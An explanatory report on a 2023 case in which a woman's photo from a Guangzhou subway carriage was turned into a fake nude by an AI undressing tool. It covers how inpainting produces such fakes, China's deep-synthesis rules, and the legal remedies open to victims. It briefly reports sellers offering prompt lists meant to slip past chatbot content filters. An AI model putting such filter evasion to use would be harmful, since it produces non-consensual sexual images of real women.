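# The Guangzhou metro photo faked into a nude with AI, March 2023

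## What happened to the photo, and how such a fake is made

In March 2023 a fake picture of a naked young woman in a subway carriage in Guangzhou, a large city in southern China, spread across Chinese social media as if it were real. Somebody had put an ordinary photo of the woman, clothed, through an AI undressing tool, which generates a naked body where the clothes were.

The fake appeared about two months after China's Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services (the Deep Synthesis Provisions) came into force on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using generative algorithms to make or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, and it includes deepfakes. This makes the case an early test of what such rules can do for a private person.

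### From an ordinary post to a fake nude

Almost all the detail comes from one article, *ChatGPT Gold Rush* (Wang, 2023), published on 17 May 2023 in the English-language magazine The World of Chinese. According to Wang, the woman posted the original photo in July 2022 on Xiaohongshu, a social media app used mostly by young women. It showed her posing in the carriage in her everyday clothes. Wang reports nothing more about the photo until March 2023.

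In March 2023, the altered version began to spread. To people who had not seen the original, it appeared to show a woman stripped naked in front of other passengers, and Wang describes fear and outrage among those who saw it. People soon learned that it was fake, though Wang does not explain who first matched it to the old post. Readers found that post, and one commented, "Is AI crime coming?"

On 9 March the woman wrote that she would "defend her rights". If the fake first spread in March, she responded within nine days. It is unclear what she planned, because the usual Chinese expression, *weiquan*, can mean anything from complaining to a platform to filing a lawsuit. When Wang's article came out ten weeks later, whoever had posted the fake had faced no consequences, and similar software was still available online.

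Journalists at the time treated the case as a sign of what consumer AI would bring. Wang compared it with two other fakes from the same months. In February, a WeChat user had ChatGPT write a false notice about traffic restrictions in Hangzhou. The authorities denied the story, and local police made the user apologise. In late April, police in Gansu province found an invented report of a deadly train accident, and by mid-May the person suspected of making it with ChatGPT was facing charges. Wang reported no similar police action in the Guangzhou case. This contrast may not mean much, because the Hangzhou user had shown the text to a chat group and was presumably easy to find, while no account contains any clue about who posted the subway picture.

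### How good the evidence is

Two Chinese outlets confirm the core of the story, each in a single sentence. Xinmin Weekly (2023), a Shanghai news magazine, mentioned it that June in an article on AI fraud. The state broadcaster's CCTV News mentioned it in *普通生活照被生成不雅照，起底“AI脱衣”黑色产业链* (2026), a report on the illegal trade in undressing software. The table compares the three accounts.

| Point | Wang, May 2023 | Xinmin Weekly, June 2023 | CCTV News, July 2026 |
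|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made nude from a real subway photo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Date of the original post | July 2022 | Not given | March 2023 |
| Where she posted it | Xiaohongshu | Not given | "A social platform" |
| Rumours that came with the fake | Not described | Sexual rumours, no wording | Vile rumours, no wording |
| Her response | Post of 9 March | Not given | Not given |
| Harm to her | Not described | Great impact on work and life | Not described |
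| What happened to the poster | Nothing by 17 May 2023 | Not given | Not given |
| Police report or removal of the fake | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The accounts disagree about when she posted the original. Wang's date is more credible because Wang wrote within weeks of the events and quotes a comment on the post itself, whereas CCTV News gives a single date for the posting, the faking and the spread, all in one sentence. The difference matters a little because the best-known open image model, which anyone could download and adapt, came out in August 2022. By Wang's date, the woman posted her photo a month earlier, when the risk to a picture like hers was much smaller than it soon became.

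Xinmin Weekly describes the rumours as *zao huangyao*, literally "making yellow rumours", which means inventing sexual stories about someone. This indicates that the picture circulated with text about her sexual conduct. Neither Chinese outlet quotes a caption or names a platform on which the fake circulated, so it is impossible to say whether most people believed they were looking at an assault, a stunt or something else. The claim that her work and life were damaged is entirely plausible, but it rests on one sentence in Xinmin Weekly, which gives no example and does not quote her.

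It is unconfirmed whether she went to the police or whether any platform removed the fake. Either may have happened without being reported. The prosecutors in the CCTV report speak about other defendants, so their remarks are not an official finding on the Guangzhou case. One of those defendants, a seller of undressing software whom a Beijing court convicted in May 2026, started his business in August 2023, five months after the subway picture spread.

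Two other incidents could be confused with this one. In June 2023 a university student accused an older man of secretly photographing her on the Guangzhou metro. Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news site, reported that a video of the confrontation showed no photos of her on his phone. AI was not involved. In March 2026 a different woman, also a student, learned from a stranger that an AI-made nude based on her everyday photo was on a pornographic website. CCTV News opened its report with her case and discussed the faked Guangzhou metro photo much later, so a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

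### How an undressing tool works

The word "undressing" is misleading, because a camera records only the light coming off the surface of the clothes, and no software can recover from the photo what they covered. A prosecutor from Beijing's Haidian district told CCTV News that these tools forge and redraw the image rather than actually removing clothes.

The standard technique is inpainting, in which an image model redraws one marked region of a picture to fit the untouched rest. It has many harmless uses, such as repairing a scratched photo or removing a stranger from a holiday snap. In an undressing tool, the software first marks the area that the clothes cover. "One-click" tools do this automatically, so the user needs no skill. An image model then fills the marked area with a generated body, and the software joins the new patch to the old photo.

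Most recent tools use a diffusion model to fill the marked region. Developers train such a model by adding random noise to a very large number of pictures and adjusting the model until it can remove the noise. The trained model can then turn pure noise into a new picture in many small steps. In inpainting, only the marked region starts as noise. The surrounding pixels constrain every step, so the new skin matches the tone of the face and the light in the carriage, and the new body continues the pose of the visible limbs.

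A little algebra makes clear what is real in the result. Let *x* be the original photo and *g* the picture that the model generates. Let *m* be a mask, equal to 1 wherever there were clothes and 0 everywhere else. In the simplest case the fake, *y*, is

*y = m·g + (1 − m)·x*

Where *m* is 0, as it is for the woman's face and the carriage around her, the fake is identical to the original. Where *m* is 1, the image comes from *g*, which the model produces from the visible parts of the photo, patterns it learned from pictures of other people, and random noise. None of these contains information about the woman's body beneath her clothes. Two runs on the same photo, starting from different noise, would produce two different bodies, neither of them hers. Her pose and general build do affect the result, but those are already visible in the clothed photo.

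The fake reveals nothing about her, but it can still humiliate her because viewers recognise her face and cannot tell that the rest is invented.

The real surroundings make the fake much more convincing. Viewers who suspect a fake tend to look for a badly joined neck, a strange background or light from the wrong side. In the subway picture, the head, the light and the carriage all came from the original photo. A forger who invents the whole scene has many more chances to make a mistake. Xinmin Weekly reports that several lawyers received blackmail messages with pictures that combined their own faces with forged bodies and settings, and they could tell at a glance that these were fake.

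But a fake that keeps most of a real photo is also easy to expose once the photo turns up. Subtracting *x* from *y* in the formula above leaves *m·(g − x)*, which is zero outside the clothed area, though in practice resizing and compression add small differences. Two separate photos from a moving train would never agree so closely, because passengers shift and the light changes. A viewer comparing the two pictures can therefore see that they show the same moment, with only the clothes missing from the second. The date of the Xiaohongshu post then shows which version came first.

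Comparing the fake with the original shows that somebody altered the photo, but not with what software. None of the three accounts mentions a technical examination, so the claim that AI was used rests on the reporters' word, though nothing about the case makes it doubtful. The comparison also requires someone to find the original. The woman in Guangzhou had posted hers publicly, with a date, but a victim whose picture came from a private chat or a classmate's phone may have no such post. Even when a fake is exposed, the correction does not reach everybody who has already seen it.

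Researchers have looked for ways to protect photos in advance. *BODYBENCH* (2026) evaluates one family of these, "adversarial" defences against inpainting by undressing tools. Such defences aim to disrupt the image model by changing a photo's pixels too slightly for people to notice. The owner has to apply them before posting, so they cannot protect a clean copy that has been online since July 2022.

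### The tools before and after 2023

Undressing software already existed when the Guangzhou picture appeared. In June 2019 an anonymous developer released a desktop program that made fake nudes from photos of women, using an older kind of image generator, and withdrew it within days after journalists wrote about it. Copies kept circulating. Before 2023, the best-known victims of sexual deepfakes were prominent women, whose faces people had pasted into pornographic videos. Indicator, a publication that investigates deception online, dates the change to 2023, when general-purpose AI models made it possible to target any woman with an internet connection and one photo. The title of a 2026 study of such content on the anonymous message board 4chan, *From Celebrities to Anyone*, describes the same shift. The Guangzhou case fits it, since the forger had a single snapshot of a woman who was not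 a celebrity.

Image quality had also improved. Earlier fakes were often blurry, according to an analyst at Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, quoted in *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring* (Murphy, 2023). Graphika linked the growing popularity of undressing services to the release of several open-source diffusion models, which app developers could use free of charge. Building a tool no longer took much expertise. The prosecutors in the Beijing case told CCTV News that the seller took a foreign company's open-source image model, trained it further and sold the result as a package.

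Graphika counted 24 million visitors to undressing websites in September 2023 alone. It also found that links advertising such services on social media, including X and Reddit, had increased by more than 2,400% since the start of that year. The subway picture spread near the beginning of this surge. Murphy noted that many of the services worked only on women.

Graphika's figure is not comparable with Indicator's later count of more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, because Graphika counted people rather than visits and neither number covers the whole market. Visits in Indicator's own series rose 4% over the preceding six months. When regulators go after one site at a time, others appear. The sites also depend on ordinary internet businesses, including advertising networks, app stores and login services. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps this wider set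 of technologies.

Indicator's 2026 audit, *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*, identified at least 4,431 ads for AI nudifiers on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, since 4 December 2025. Meta had promised a crackdown in June 2025. Some of the ads led to services that never delivered the promised nudes, apparently because they were scams, so the count is a better guide to demand than to the number of working tools.

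These figures are a poor guide to China, where the authorities block Facebook, Instagram, X and Reddit. The Chinese coverage of the Guangzhou case includes no comparable count. In 2026, more than three years after the subway picture, a CCTV News reporter searched Chinese social platforms and still found tutorials on undressing people in photos, with users in the comments asking where to get the software.

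## What China's deep-synthesis rules required, and where they fell short

The tutorials that CCTV News found in 2026 were circulating despite some of the strictest deepfake rules in the world. In *Should A.I.-generated deepfakes be labeled?* (2023), Mollman quotes Graham Webster, who runs Stanford University's DigiChina Project on Chinese technology policy, calling the Deep Synthesis Provisions "one of the world's first large-scale efforts" against deepfakes.

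The Provisions clearly prohibited a picture like the one from the Guangzhou subway, at least if its maker used an online service. But nearly all the practical duties they impose fall on providers of such services, and nobody knows whether the maker used one.

### The duties and who bears them

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the deep-synthesis rules, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), jointly with the ministries for industry and public security. Article 23 of the 25-article text distinguishes three roles. A service provider offers a deep-synthesis service, a technical supporter supplies the technology behind it, and a user makes or spreads content with it. Each can be a company or an individual.

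Under Article 2, the Provisions apply to anyone who uses deep-synthesis technology in China to provide an internet information service. The broad definition of the technology includes generating and repairing images, so an undressing tool qualifies. It is less certain that such a tool is also a "service", since some are programs that people run at home.

Under Article 6, nobody may use a deep-synthesis service to make, copy, publish or spread information that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, or to infringe other people's lawful rights. The article does not list the prohibited information, but one of the regulations the Provisions are based on, the Measures on Internet Information Services, has long banned obscene content and content that insults or defames people. A fake nude of a real woman, posted with sexual rumours, plainly falls within this ban.

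The service provider has the most work to do:

- **Identity (Article 9).** It must verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone or ID card number, and may not let unverified users publish anything.
- **Review (Article 10).** It must check both what users put in and what comes out, by software or by hand. It must also keep logs, act on unlawful content and report it to the authorities.
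- **Complaints (Article 12).** It must offer users and the public a convenient way to complain, and publish its procedure and response times.
- **Labels (Articles 16 and 17).** It must mark everything its service produces in a way that does not disturb use. It must add a conspicuous label where the public might mistake the result for something real.

Article 18 forbids anyone to remove or hide these labels.

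Article 14 requires providers and technical supporters whose tools can edit "biometric information such as faces and voices" to prompt users to inform the person being edited and get that person's separate consent. The user must obtain the consent, and the article does not require the provider to check. Article 13 requires app stores to check that deep-synthesis apps have the required security assessment and registration, and to reject or remove those that break the rules.

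The Provisions set no fines of their own. Under Article 22, authorities punish providers and technical supporters under other laws, with heavier penalties if the consequences are serious, and police can pursue anyone who commits a public-order offence or a crime. The January 2022 draft, *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (DigiChina translation, 2022), had included fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for providers who refused to correct violations or committed serious ones.

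A social platform that merely hosts a fake made elsewhere is not a service provider under the rules, because it did not offer the tool. Article 12 therefore gave the woman a right to complain to the makers of the undressing tool, if she could find them, but she could hold the platforms where people were viewing the picture accountable only under other internet laws.

### The subway photo under three assumptions

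Wang called the tool "one-click" software, which could mean a Chinese service, a foreign website or a program on the user's own computer. The table shows how each duty would apply to each of them.

| Duty | Who bears it | Service run in China | Website run from abroad | Open-source software on the maker's computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unlawful content (Art. 6) | Everybody | Maker broke it | Maker probably broke it | Doubtful, as there is no service |
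| Real-name registration (Art. 9) | Service provider | Maker's identity on file | Hard to enforce | No provider |
| Review of inputs and outputs (Art. 10) | Service provider | Should have stopped the fake | Hard to enforce | No provider |
| Consent prompt (Art. 14) | Service provider, technical supporter | Required if the tool edits biometric information | Hard to enforce | Nobody in a position to prompt |
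| Labels (Arts. 16–17) | Service provider | Required | Hard to enforce | No provider |
| Complaint channel (Art. 12) | Service provider | Required, but she must know which service | Hard to enforce | No provider |
| App-store checks (Art. 13) | App stores | Required if the tool was an app | Do not cover a website | Do not cover a direct download |
| Penalties (Art. 22) | Provider and supporter; police can pursue anybody | Provider and maker | In practice, only the maker | Maker, under other laws |

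The rules work best against a service run in China. In principle, investigators could use the hidden mark in the picture to identify the service, then use the service's logs to find the account and its verified phone number. But a provider that reviewed its outputs would never have released the picture. The rules depend on providers wanting to stay in business legally, and somebody whose only product is fake nudes has little reason to register users or attach labels.

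Article 2's wording makes it debatable whether the rules cover a foreign website, since a site run from abroad may not be providing its service "in" China. Even if the rules do apply, the CAC has little power over the operator. Police can still act against the person who used the site. The suspect in the Gansu train-crash case had allegedly used ChatGPT, which was not officially available in China, and police still detained him. Hamilton (2023), in *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story*, described this as one of the first enforcement actions under the deepfake rules. Twenty-one accounts, all belonging to one media company in southern China, had spread the story. The police presumably found him through those accounts, without help from the AI provider.

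The Provisions are hardest to apply to open-source software run on a private computer. Article 6 prohibits using deep-synthesis *services* for unlawful ends, and Article 23 defines a user as someone who uses such a service. On a literal reading, a man who downloads a free image model, makes a fake nude at home and posts it has not broken the Provisions, though he has almost certainly broken other laws.

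Under all three assumptions, somebody still had to post the picture. China's Cybersecurity Law has required social platforms to verify account holders' identities since 2017, so the first person to post it on a Chinese platform probably used an account linked to their real name. Attempts to trace the picture's source could have failed if it came from a foreign platform or a bought account. No report of the case mentions such an attempt.

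### Is a redrawn body "biometric information"?

Article 14 was the only part of the Provisions that gave the woman a say, and it is unclear whether it covered her. The article's term, *shengwu shibie xinxi*, refers to biological information that identifies somebody. Her face identifies her, but the tool probably left it untouched, and the body it added was invented and identifies nobody. Article 23 also supports a narrow reading, because it classes image generation and image repair (*tuxiang xiufu*, also the usual Chinese term for inpainting) as ways of editing "non-biological" features.

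Article 14 arguably covers more than faces and voices, which it gives only as examples. Article 23 counts "editing personal attributes" and "manipulating posture" among the technologies that alter biological features. The duty also depends on what a tool can do, so a general image editor that can change faces has to show the prompt even if this user changed only the clothes.

The narrow reading is closer to the wording, but it would oddly require the woman's consent to paste her face onto a naked body and not to put a naked body under her face. The Supreme People's Court avoided this problem in September 2026 with guidelines that, according to CNA's *China's top court posts guidelines on deepfakes, AI disputes* (2026), require consent for "recognisable digital replicas", and people could certainly recognise the woman in the faked photo.

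Either way, the practical difference in March 2023 would have been small, because a person secretly making a nude of a stranger would have dismissed a reminder to ask her permission and continued.

### What a label would have done for her

The label rules don't depend on the biometric question, because Article 17 covers any service that significantly alters content. With a visible label on the subway picture, viewers would have known at once that it was fake, without anyone having to find the old Xiaohongshu post.

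A label would have done nothing about the nudity. Singapore Law Watch's *Deepfake nudes inflict real harm despite being fake* recounts the case of a Singaporean content creator who found deepfake nudes of herself online in August 2023. The person who posted them falsely claimed that they came from her account on a subscription site for adult content. A label would have undermined this claim, but she would still have had to track down websites and ask for the pictures' removal from search results, a task she called "humiliating". Free Nora, a feminist media collective in China, calls fakes of ordinary women "digital public shaming" and objects that strangers can take a woman's face and sexually degrade it at will. This objection applies equally to labelled pictures.

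This is a good objection to relying on labels alone, but under the Provisions a labelled nude still violates Article 6. Deception was also a large part of the harm in Guangzhou, where sexual rumours came with the fake. A label would largely solve the problem of a woman's colleagues believing such rumours.

The Provisions relied on the tool's provider to label the picture, which an illegal service would be unlikely to do. China's measures on labelling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, also apply to the platforms that distribute it. They require a hidden label in the file's metadata as well as visible labels. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers if they find it or detect other traces of AI. Had this rule existed in 2023, a platform might have marked the subway picture as suspected AI content even if the maker had used software at home. But a screenshot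 removes the metadata, so labelling would then depend on how well the platform could detect other traces of AI.

### Were the definitions too vague?

Hamilton criticised the Provisions for offering "only vague definitions" of many kinds of forbidden content, and a comparison with the 2022 draft supports this. The draft explicitly named obscenity, pornography and information that harms a person's reputation, likeness or privacy. The final Article 6 replaced this list with a general reference to whatever other laws prohibit. It has a separate sentence on fake news, which would cover an invented train crash, but the final text does not describe what undressing tools do to their victims.

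This probably mattered little for the subway picture, though, because the older rules on obscenity and insult were clear enough that nobody could seriously have argued it was lawful. The vague terms that could have helped the maker are "service" and "biometric information", which decide whether any of the specific duties apply.

### New rules and campaigns

On 11 April 2023, about a month after the fake spread, the CAC published draft measures on generative AI. According to Wang, they prohibited AI models from producing obscene content and required providers to label what their models made and verify users' identities. They were a response to products like ChatGPT, and nothing connects them to the Guangzhou case. The final version came into force on 15 August 2023, according to *中国人工智能监管新规* (2023) by the law firm Latham & Watkins. It covers services offered to the public in China but does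 not apply to a private person running a model at home. The CAC can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules, so the final version deals with foreign websites more directly than the Provisions do.

In late April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI, this time explicitly targeting undressing. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, reported that the campaign covered tutorials for "one-click undress" apps and face-swapping tools. The authorities and platforms dealt with 3,500 mini apps, small programs that run inside larger apps such as WeChat. These included undressing apps, which WeChat's owner, Tencent, removed. Tencent also seems to have removed videos explaining how to reach ChatGPT, so the campaign was partly about political control. Chinese-language undressing software remained easy to find on Telegram, a messaging app that is blocked in China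 but still widely used there.

A further campaign followed in 2026. By 2 September, the CAC had counted more than 5.61 million deleted items, 49,000 accounts penalised and 2,400 websites and apps dealt with. These totals don't show how much the campaign helped women like the one in Guangzhou, because they also include fake disaster footage, disturbing cartoons for children and AI parodies of classic novels. The CAC's published examples of punished accounts include face-swapped pictures of public figures and chatbots with pornographic content, but no case of a private adult whose photo had been turned into a nude. Platforms also told the CAC that they had expanded their databases of faces to catch impersonation, though these presumably work better for film stars than for women whom the platforms have no reason to know.

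The CAC has also drafted cyberbullying rules that cover abuse involving AI and would require platforms to detect it and keep records, as Stan (2026) reported in *China drafts cyberbullying rules that reach AI-generated abuse*. These rules would place duties on the platforms where fakes cause harm, which the Deep Synthesis Provisions largely failed to do.

### Weak enforcement, or rules aimed at the wrong people?

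Many Chinese activists think the main failure is enforcement. In *‘Women’s bodies exploited at an unprecedented scale’*, Lau (2025) reported their criticism that the authorities seem more interested in censoring material than in punishing the people who make it. The campaign figures fit this criticism, since they cover deletions and closed accounts but not arrests or victims helped.

The best evidence for this view comes from a tool that all the rules cover. In February 2026 Free Nora, an informal group, accused internet users of making pornographic images of real women with Doubao, a chatbot owned by the Chinese technology company ByteDance. The group had earlier collected evidence and supported victims after a scandal over intimate images on Telegram, according to *MaskPark and the Silence around China’s Gender-Based Violence Online* (2025). The South China Morning Post's *‘Digital public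 shaming’* reported the accusation and said that ByteDance had not replied to its request for comment. Doubao was China's most popular chatbot, with 155 million weekly users in late December 2025. If Free Nora is right, the review of inputs and outputs under Article 10 failed at a company that the CAC can easily supervise.

However, a filter can fail even when the company tries to make it work. Cao (2026), in *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI*, described online sellers who teach customers to make pornography with AI and promise that their instructions will evade detection. Some sell lists of suitable prompts for less than 10 yuan. So the Doubao images, if they are as common as Free Nora says, don't prove that ByteDance ignored its duties, though they do show that requiring a company to review content falls far short of guaranteeing that such images are blocked.

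Caixin Global's *China Grapples With Its Own Epidemic of Deepfake Porn and Fraud* (2026) locates the problem in the design of the rules, arguing that safeguards and labels bind mainly the big platforms, while individuals with foreign open-source models escape them. Such models are easy to get, and Chinese rules on service providers cannot recall one that somebody has already downloaded. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that a European watchdog tested nine of the top image tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and seven of them would undress a woman in response to a plain request.

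This argument is correct about a skilled user working alone, but most users want something that works with one click. They depend on people who package the models, advertise them and take payment, and the authorities can go after these people. App stores can help too. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by a think tank that studies online harms, found undressing apps through ordinary searches in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer found them. Google's store does not operate in China, but Article 13 gives Chinese app stores a similar job, and Caixin Global reports that a company in Zhejiang province was removed from the stores after its deepfake app failed a security assessment.

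The case of the Beijing seller of undressing software shows how much such intermediaries matter and how slow enforcement can be. Several thousand people paid him for software built on a free image model because his package included examples and ready-made prompts. CCTV News reports that his first group had 27,000 members and that he raised his price from about 60 yuan in 2023 to 168 yuan in 2025. Police caught him in June 2025, almost two years after he started.

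## What a victim can do through courts and police

A woman whose photo has been faked into a nude can sue whoever made or posted the fake, ask the police to detain him for a few days, or seek a criminal conviction. All three routes were open in March 2023, and all work much better once somebody knows who he is. Punishing a man who sold undressing software does not directly help the women whose photos his customers used.

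### Suing over likeness and reputation

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects personality rights, including rights to one's likeness, reputation, privacy and dignity. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, gives the main articles in English in its summary of a 2023 case. Article 1018 defines a likeness as an external image by which a person can be identified. Article 1019 prohibits infringing a person's right to their likeness through "forgery by using information technology". It also prohibits making, using or publishing anyone's likeness without consent.

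These articles avoid the "biometric information" problem in the Deep Synthesis Provisions because they only require the picture to be recognisable as the woman. The ban on making a likeness also covers a fake that its maker never posts, though the victim would be unlikely to find out about it.

Article 1024 separately prohibits damaging someone's reputation by insult or defamation, which fits the sexual rumours that came with the picture. For this claim, a victim has to show that people could tell the rumours were about her and that the rumours lowered her standing. The likeness claim is easier to prove because she only has to show that the picture is recognisably her and that she did not agree to it.

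How much fault matters is disputed. Peng and Lee (2025), in *Reimagining U.S. Tort Law for Deepfake Harms*, write that liability under the Chinese rules is closer to strict liability than to American fault-based standards. But Article 3 of the Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion on AI disputes requires fault unless a statute provides otherwise. The difference hardly affects the maker of a fake nude, who acts deliberately, but it could decide a case against the company whose software he used.

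The best guide to such a lawsuit is a case that didn't involve AI, described in *Choosing evidence over shame* (Yao, 2026). In September 2023, a woman given the pseudonym Xiaoting posted a photo of herself and five former college roommates on Xiaohongshu. Within weeks, a man with 330,000 followers on the video app Douyin had copied it and asked viewers which of the women they would choose as a girlfriend for a "bride price" of 100,000 yuan. Commenters picked favourites, and a colleague of one of the women asked her whether she was recruiting a husband online.

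The man ignored requests to delete the posts. Douyin sent Xiaoting a template reply to her report, saying it could not confirm that there was an infringement or that she was the rights holder. According to Xiaoting, a police officer said the posts had not caused "substantial harm" and that the police could not open a case.

Four of the six women then sued together. Their lawyer wanted proof that the photo had spread across platforms and affected their lives. Xiaoting had screenshots and recordings, and strangers sent her copies she could not have found alone. Douyin banned the account in November 2023. The court could not reach the man, surnamed Luo, so it served him by public notice, and he did not attend the hearing in June. In September 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found that he had infringed the women's likeness and reputation rights. It ordered him to apologize in writing and pay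 12,000 yuan (about 1,740 US dollars) in compensation. By April 2026 he had not paid.

Split equally, the award comes to 3,000 yuan per plaintiff. A Chongqing court awarded the same sum on 19 May 2023, along with an apology, in the case that WIPO summarises. The plaintiff had asked for more than 50,000 yuan. The defendant ran a face-swapping app and had let paying members use the plaintiff's likeness without permission. The ruling is more useful for showing that when an operator offers the common excuse that its app has disappeared from the stores, judges can still consider whether people can get it elsewhere, whether it receives updates and who collects the money.

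A court might well award more for a fake nude, since the Civil Code allows damages for serious mental distress, but two cases are too few to predict the amount. An award of this size may not cover a lawyer's fees, and Xiaoting told Yao that she mainly wanted to deter the man.

### When nobody knows whom to sue

Luo at least had an account with a large following. If the maker of a fake is anonymous, the victim can sue the platform and ask the court to make it disclose the poster's details, which the Supreme People's Court has allowed since 2014. This fails if the poster used a foreign site or a bought account, and even a successful order may identify only somebody who reposted the fake.

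She can also demand removal even if she doesn't know who made the picture. Under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, a platform that receives a proper notice and does nothing shares liability for the additional harm. Article 7 of the Supreme People's Court's opinion applies the same principle to providers of generative AI. A user who maliciously prompts a system to produce unlawful content is liable, and so is the provider if it fails to stop the output or block the prompts after a notice. Her notice must include preliminary evidence and her real identity. To notify an AI provider, she also has to know which service made the picture.

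Article 997 of the Civil Code lets a court order someone to stop violating personality rights before it decides the case, if waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair. But in July 2023 Xinmin Weekly reported that these injunctions took so long that complaining to the platform was often more useful. Zhu Wei, a media-law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the magazine that victims asked for injunctions but the courts would not grant them.

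The 2026 opinion encourages judges to grant injunctions. In China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), court official Si Yanli explains Article 8 with the example of a victim of sexual rumours made by AI face-swapping. If she has evidence and faces irreparable harm, a court can order the user to stop and order platforms and AI providers to limit the damage. An order against a platform would help her even if the maker were still unknown. The opinion came out on 7 September 2026, so it is too early to know whether judges will become more willing to grant injunctions.

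Si's example also helps interpret Article 4 of the opinion, the consent rule for "recognisable digital replicas". The Chinese term, literally "virtual digital image", might suggest an animated double rather than an altered snapshot. But if face-swapped sexual rumours are covered, it would be very strange to exclude a fake nude with the victim's real face. The Civil Code already prohibited both, so the opinion mainly spares the victim from having to argue that the older rules apply to AI.

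### Asking the police to detain the maker

Chinese police can punish offences too minor to count as crimes with administrative detention, a short period in custody without trial. The victim needs no lawyer and does not have to identify the offender. The police must establish what happened and can get account records from platforms, which gives them a considerable advantage over a private person when the maker of the image is anonymous.

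In March 2023, the 2012 version of the *Public Security Administration Punishment Law of the People's Republic of China* applied. Under Article 42, insulting or defaming someone carried up to five days' detention or a fine of up to 500 yuan, and five to ten days' detention in more serious cases. Under Article 68, spreading obscene material carried ten to fifteen days' detention, or up to five days or a fine in minor cases.

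China Justice Observer's *China Revises Public Security Administration Punishments Law* (2025) describes the law's first major overhaul since 2005, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The revised law moved the provision on insult and defamation to Article 50 and doubled the maximum fine to 1,000 yuan, but left the detention periods unchanged. It also added harassment and stalking to the acts the article covers.

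This route can work quickly. On 28 July 2026 a woman in Renshou county, Sichuan province, reported a man surnamed Xu, whom she knew only online. According to CCTV News, he had used AI to make pictures of the two of them in bed and repeatedly sent them to her with threats, to try to force her to meet him alone. The police caught him an hour after her report and detained him for five days. CCTV News gives the legal basis as Article 42, the provision's number before the revision.

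Xu had recalled the pictures after sending them and deleted the chats from his phone. The police could still prove the case because the woman had saved screenshots. She also knew who he was, and he lived in the same county. Someone who finds a fake of herself on an account she doesn't recognize will have much less to give the police.

The bigger weakness is that the police decide whether to act. The officer who turned Xiaoting away thought the harm was too small, although the posts had reached a large audience. Detention also doesn't compensate the victim. If the police do not discover an offence within six months, they can no longer punish it under this law.

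### Defamation, and when the state prosecutes

Under Article 246 of the Criminal Law, serious insult or defamation carries up to three years in prison. But these cases are normally private prosecutions, in which the victim, not the state, must bring the case and prove it. The usual justification is that they are disputes between individuals and that a victim may prefer to settle or avoid publicity.

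She therefore has to name the accused and prove that he invented the damaging story or knowingly spread an invented one. She must also show that the circumstances were serious. Under a 2013 judicial interpretation, 5,000 views or 500 reposts of a defamatory item are enough. The subway fake was shared so widely that it probably passed this threshold easily, but somebody had to record the numbers before the posts disappeared. Since 2015, courts have been able to ask the police to help a victim of online defamation who has trouble obtaining evidence.

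The state can prosecute defamation that seriously harms social order or national interests. A case from Hangzhou shows that this rule can protect an ordinary woman, not just political interests. In 2020 two men there secretly filmed a stranger collecting a parcel and invented chat messages in which she seemed to have an affair with a courier. The police detained both men for nine days. The woman then brought a private prosecution, but after the story spread nationally, prosecutors took over. In 2021 a court gave each man a suspended one-year sentence.

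In September 2023, six months after the subway picture, China's two highest judicial bodies and its police ministry issued guidance on online violence. It acknowledges that victims struggle to identify attackers they don't know and to gather evidence, and that the cost of defending their rights is extremely high. The guidance created no new crime. Zhou Jiahai of the Supreme People's Court told journalists that online violence covers several existing offences, such as insult, defamation and infringing personal information.

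Under the guidance, the state should step in if, for example, an offender picks an ordinary member of the public at random and the material spreads widely, drawing many vulgar or malicious comments. China Daily's *Guideline urges harsher penalties for cyberbullies* reports that people who invent sexual stories to violate someone's dignity, or use generative AI to post illegal information, should receive heavier punishments. The Chinese text of the guidance specifically mentions deep synthesis. A fake like the subway picture could meet the conditions for both state intervention and heavier punishment, but it would first have to qualify as an offence under existing law.

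### Prison for sellers

The best-known prison sentences for fake nudes in China have gone to people who sold them. A technician at a Beijing internet company, surnamed Bai, advertised "AI stripping" from June to August 2023. According to CCTV News, he sold nearly 7,000 pictures to 351 buyers at 1.5 yuan each and earned almost 10,000 yuan. Customers asked him for fake nudes of students, teachers and female colleagues. A prosecutor said Bai knew that buyers might use the pictures for blackmail or spread them further.

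Prosecutors in Beijing's Haidian district charged him with producing and selling obscene materials for profit, and he received three years in prison in 2024. Global Times' *Man accused of using AI to create fake nude photos* (2024) reports that he pleaded guilty and also faced civil liability for misusing personal information and harming the public interest. The court found just over 1,500 of the pictures obscene, less than a quarter of them. Chinese criminal law limits obscenity to explicit sexual content, so a fake that only shows a naked woman standing in a subway carriage might not qualify.

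The seller of undressing software, surnamed Zhang, had thousands of customers and made more than 100,000 yuan. On 19 May 2026 the Haidian court sentenced him to 18 months in prison and fined him 20,000 yuan. His offence was illegal use of information networks, which covers setting up groups and publishing information for unlawful purposes and carries at most three years. His prison term was half of Bai's, although his software probably produced far more pictures than Bai did. Peng and Lee mention a man who received a harsher sentence of more than seven years for making and distributing deepfake pornography.

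Neither Haidian charge depended on harm to any particular woman. Obscenity law protects public morals, so the number of pictures and the profit matter more than whether a victim lost her job. A 2004 judicial interpretation generally requires 200 obscene pictures for a criminal case against someone acting for profit. For someone who spreads them without profit, it requires 400, although 20,000 views can also be enough.

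### Is one free fake punished at all?

A man who makes a single fake for fun can still be punished under the law, because neither defamation nor administrative detention requires a profit motive. The police punished Xu in Sichuan even though he wasn't selling anything. His case is an imperfect test, though, because he also threatened the victim and the punishment was for harassment.

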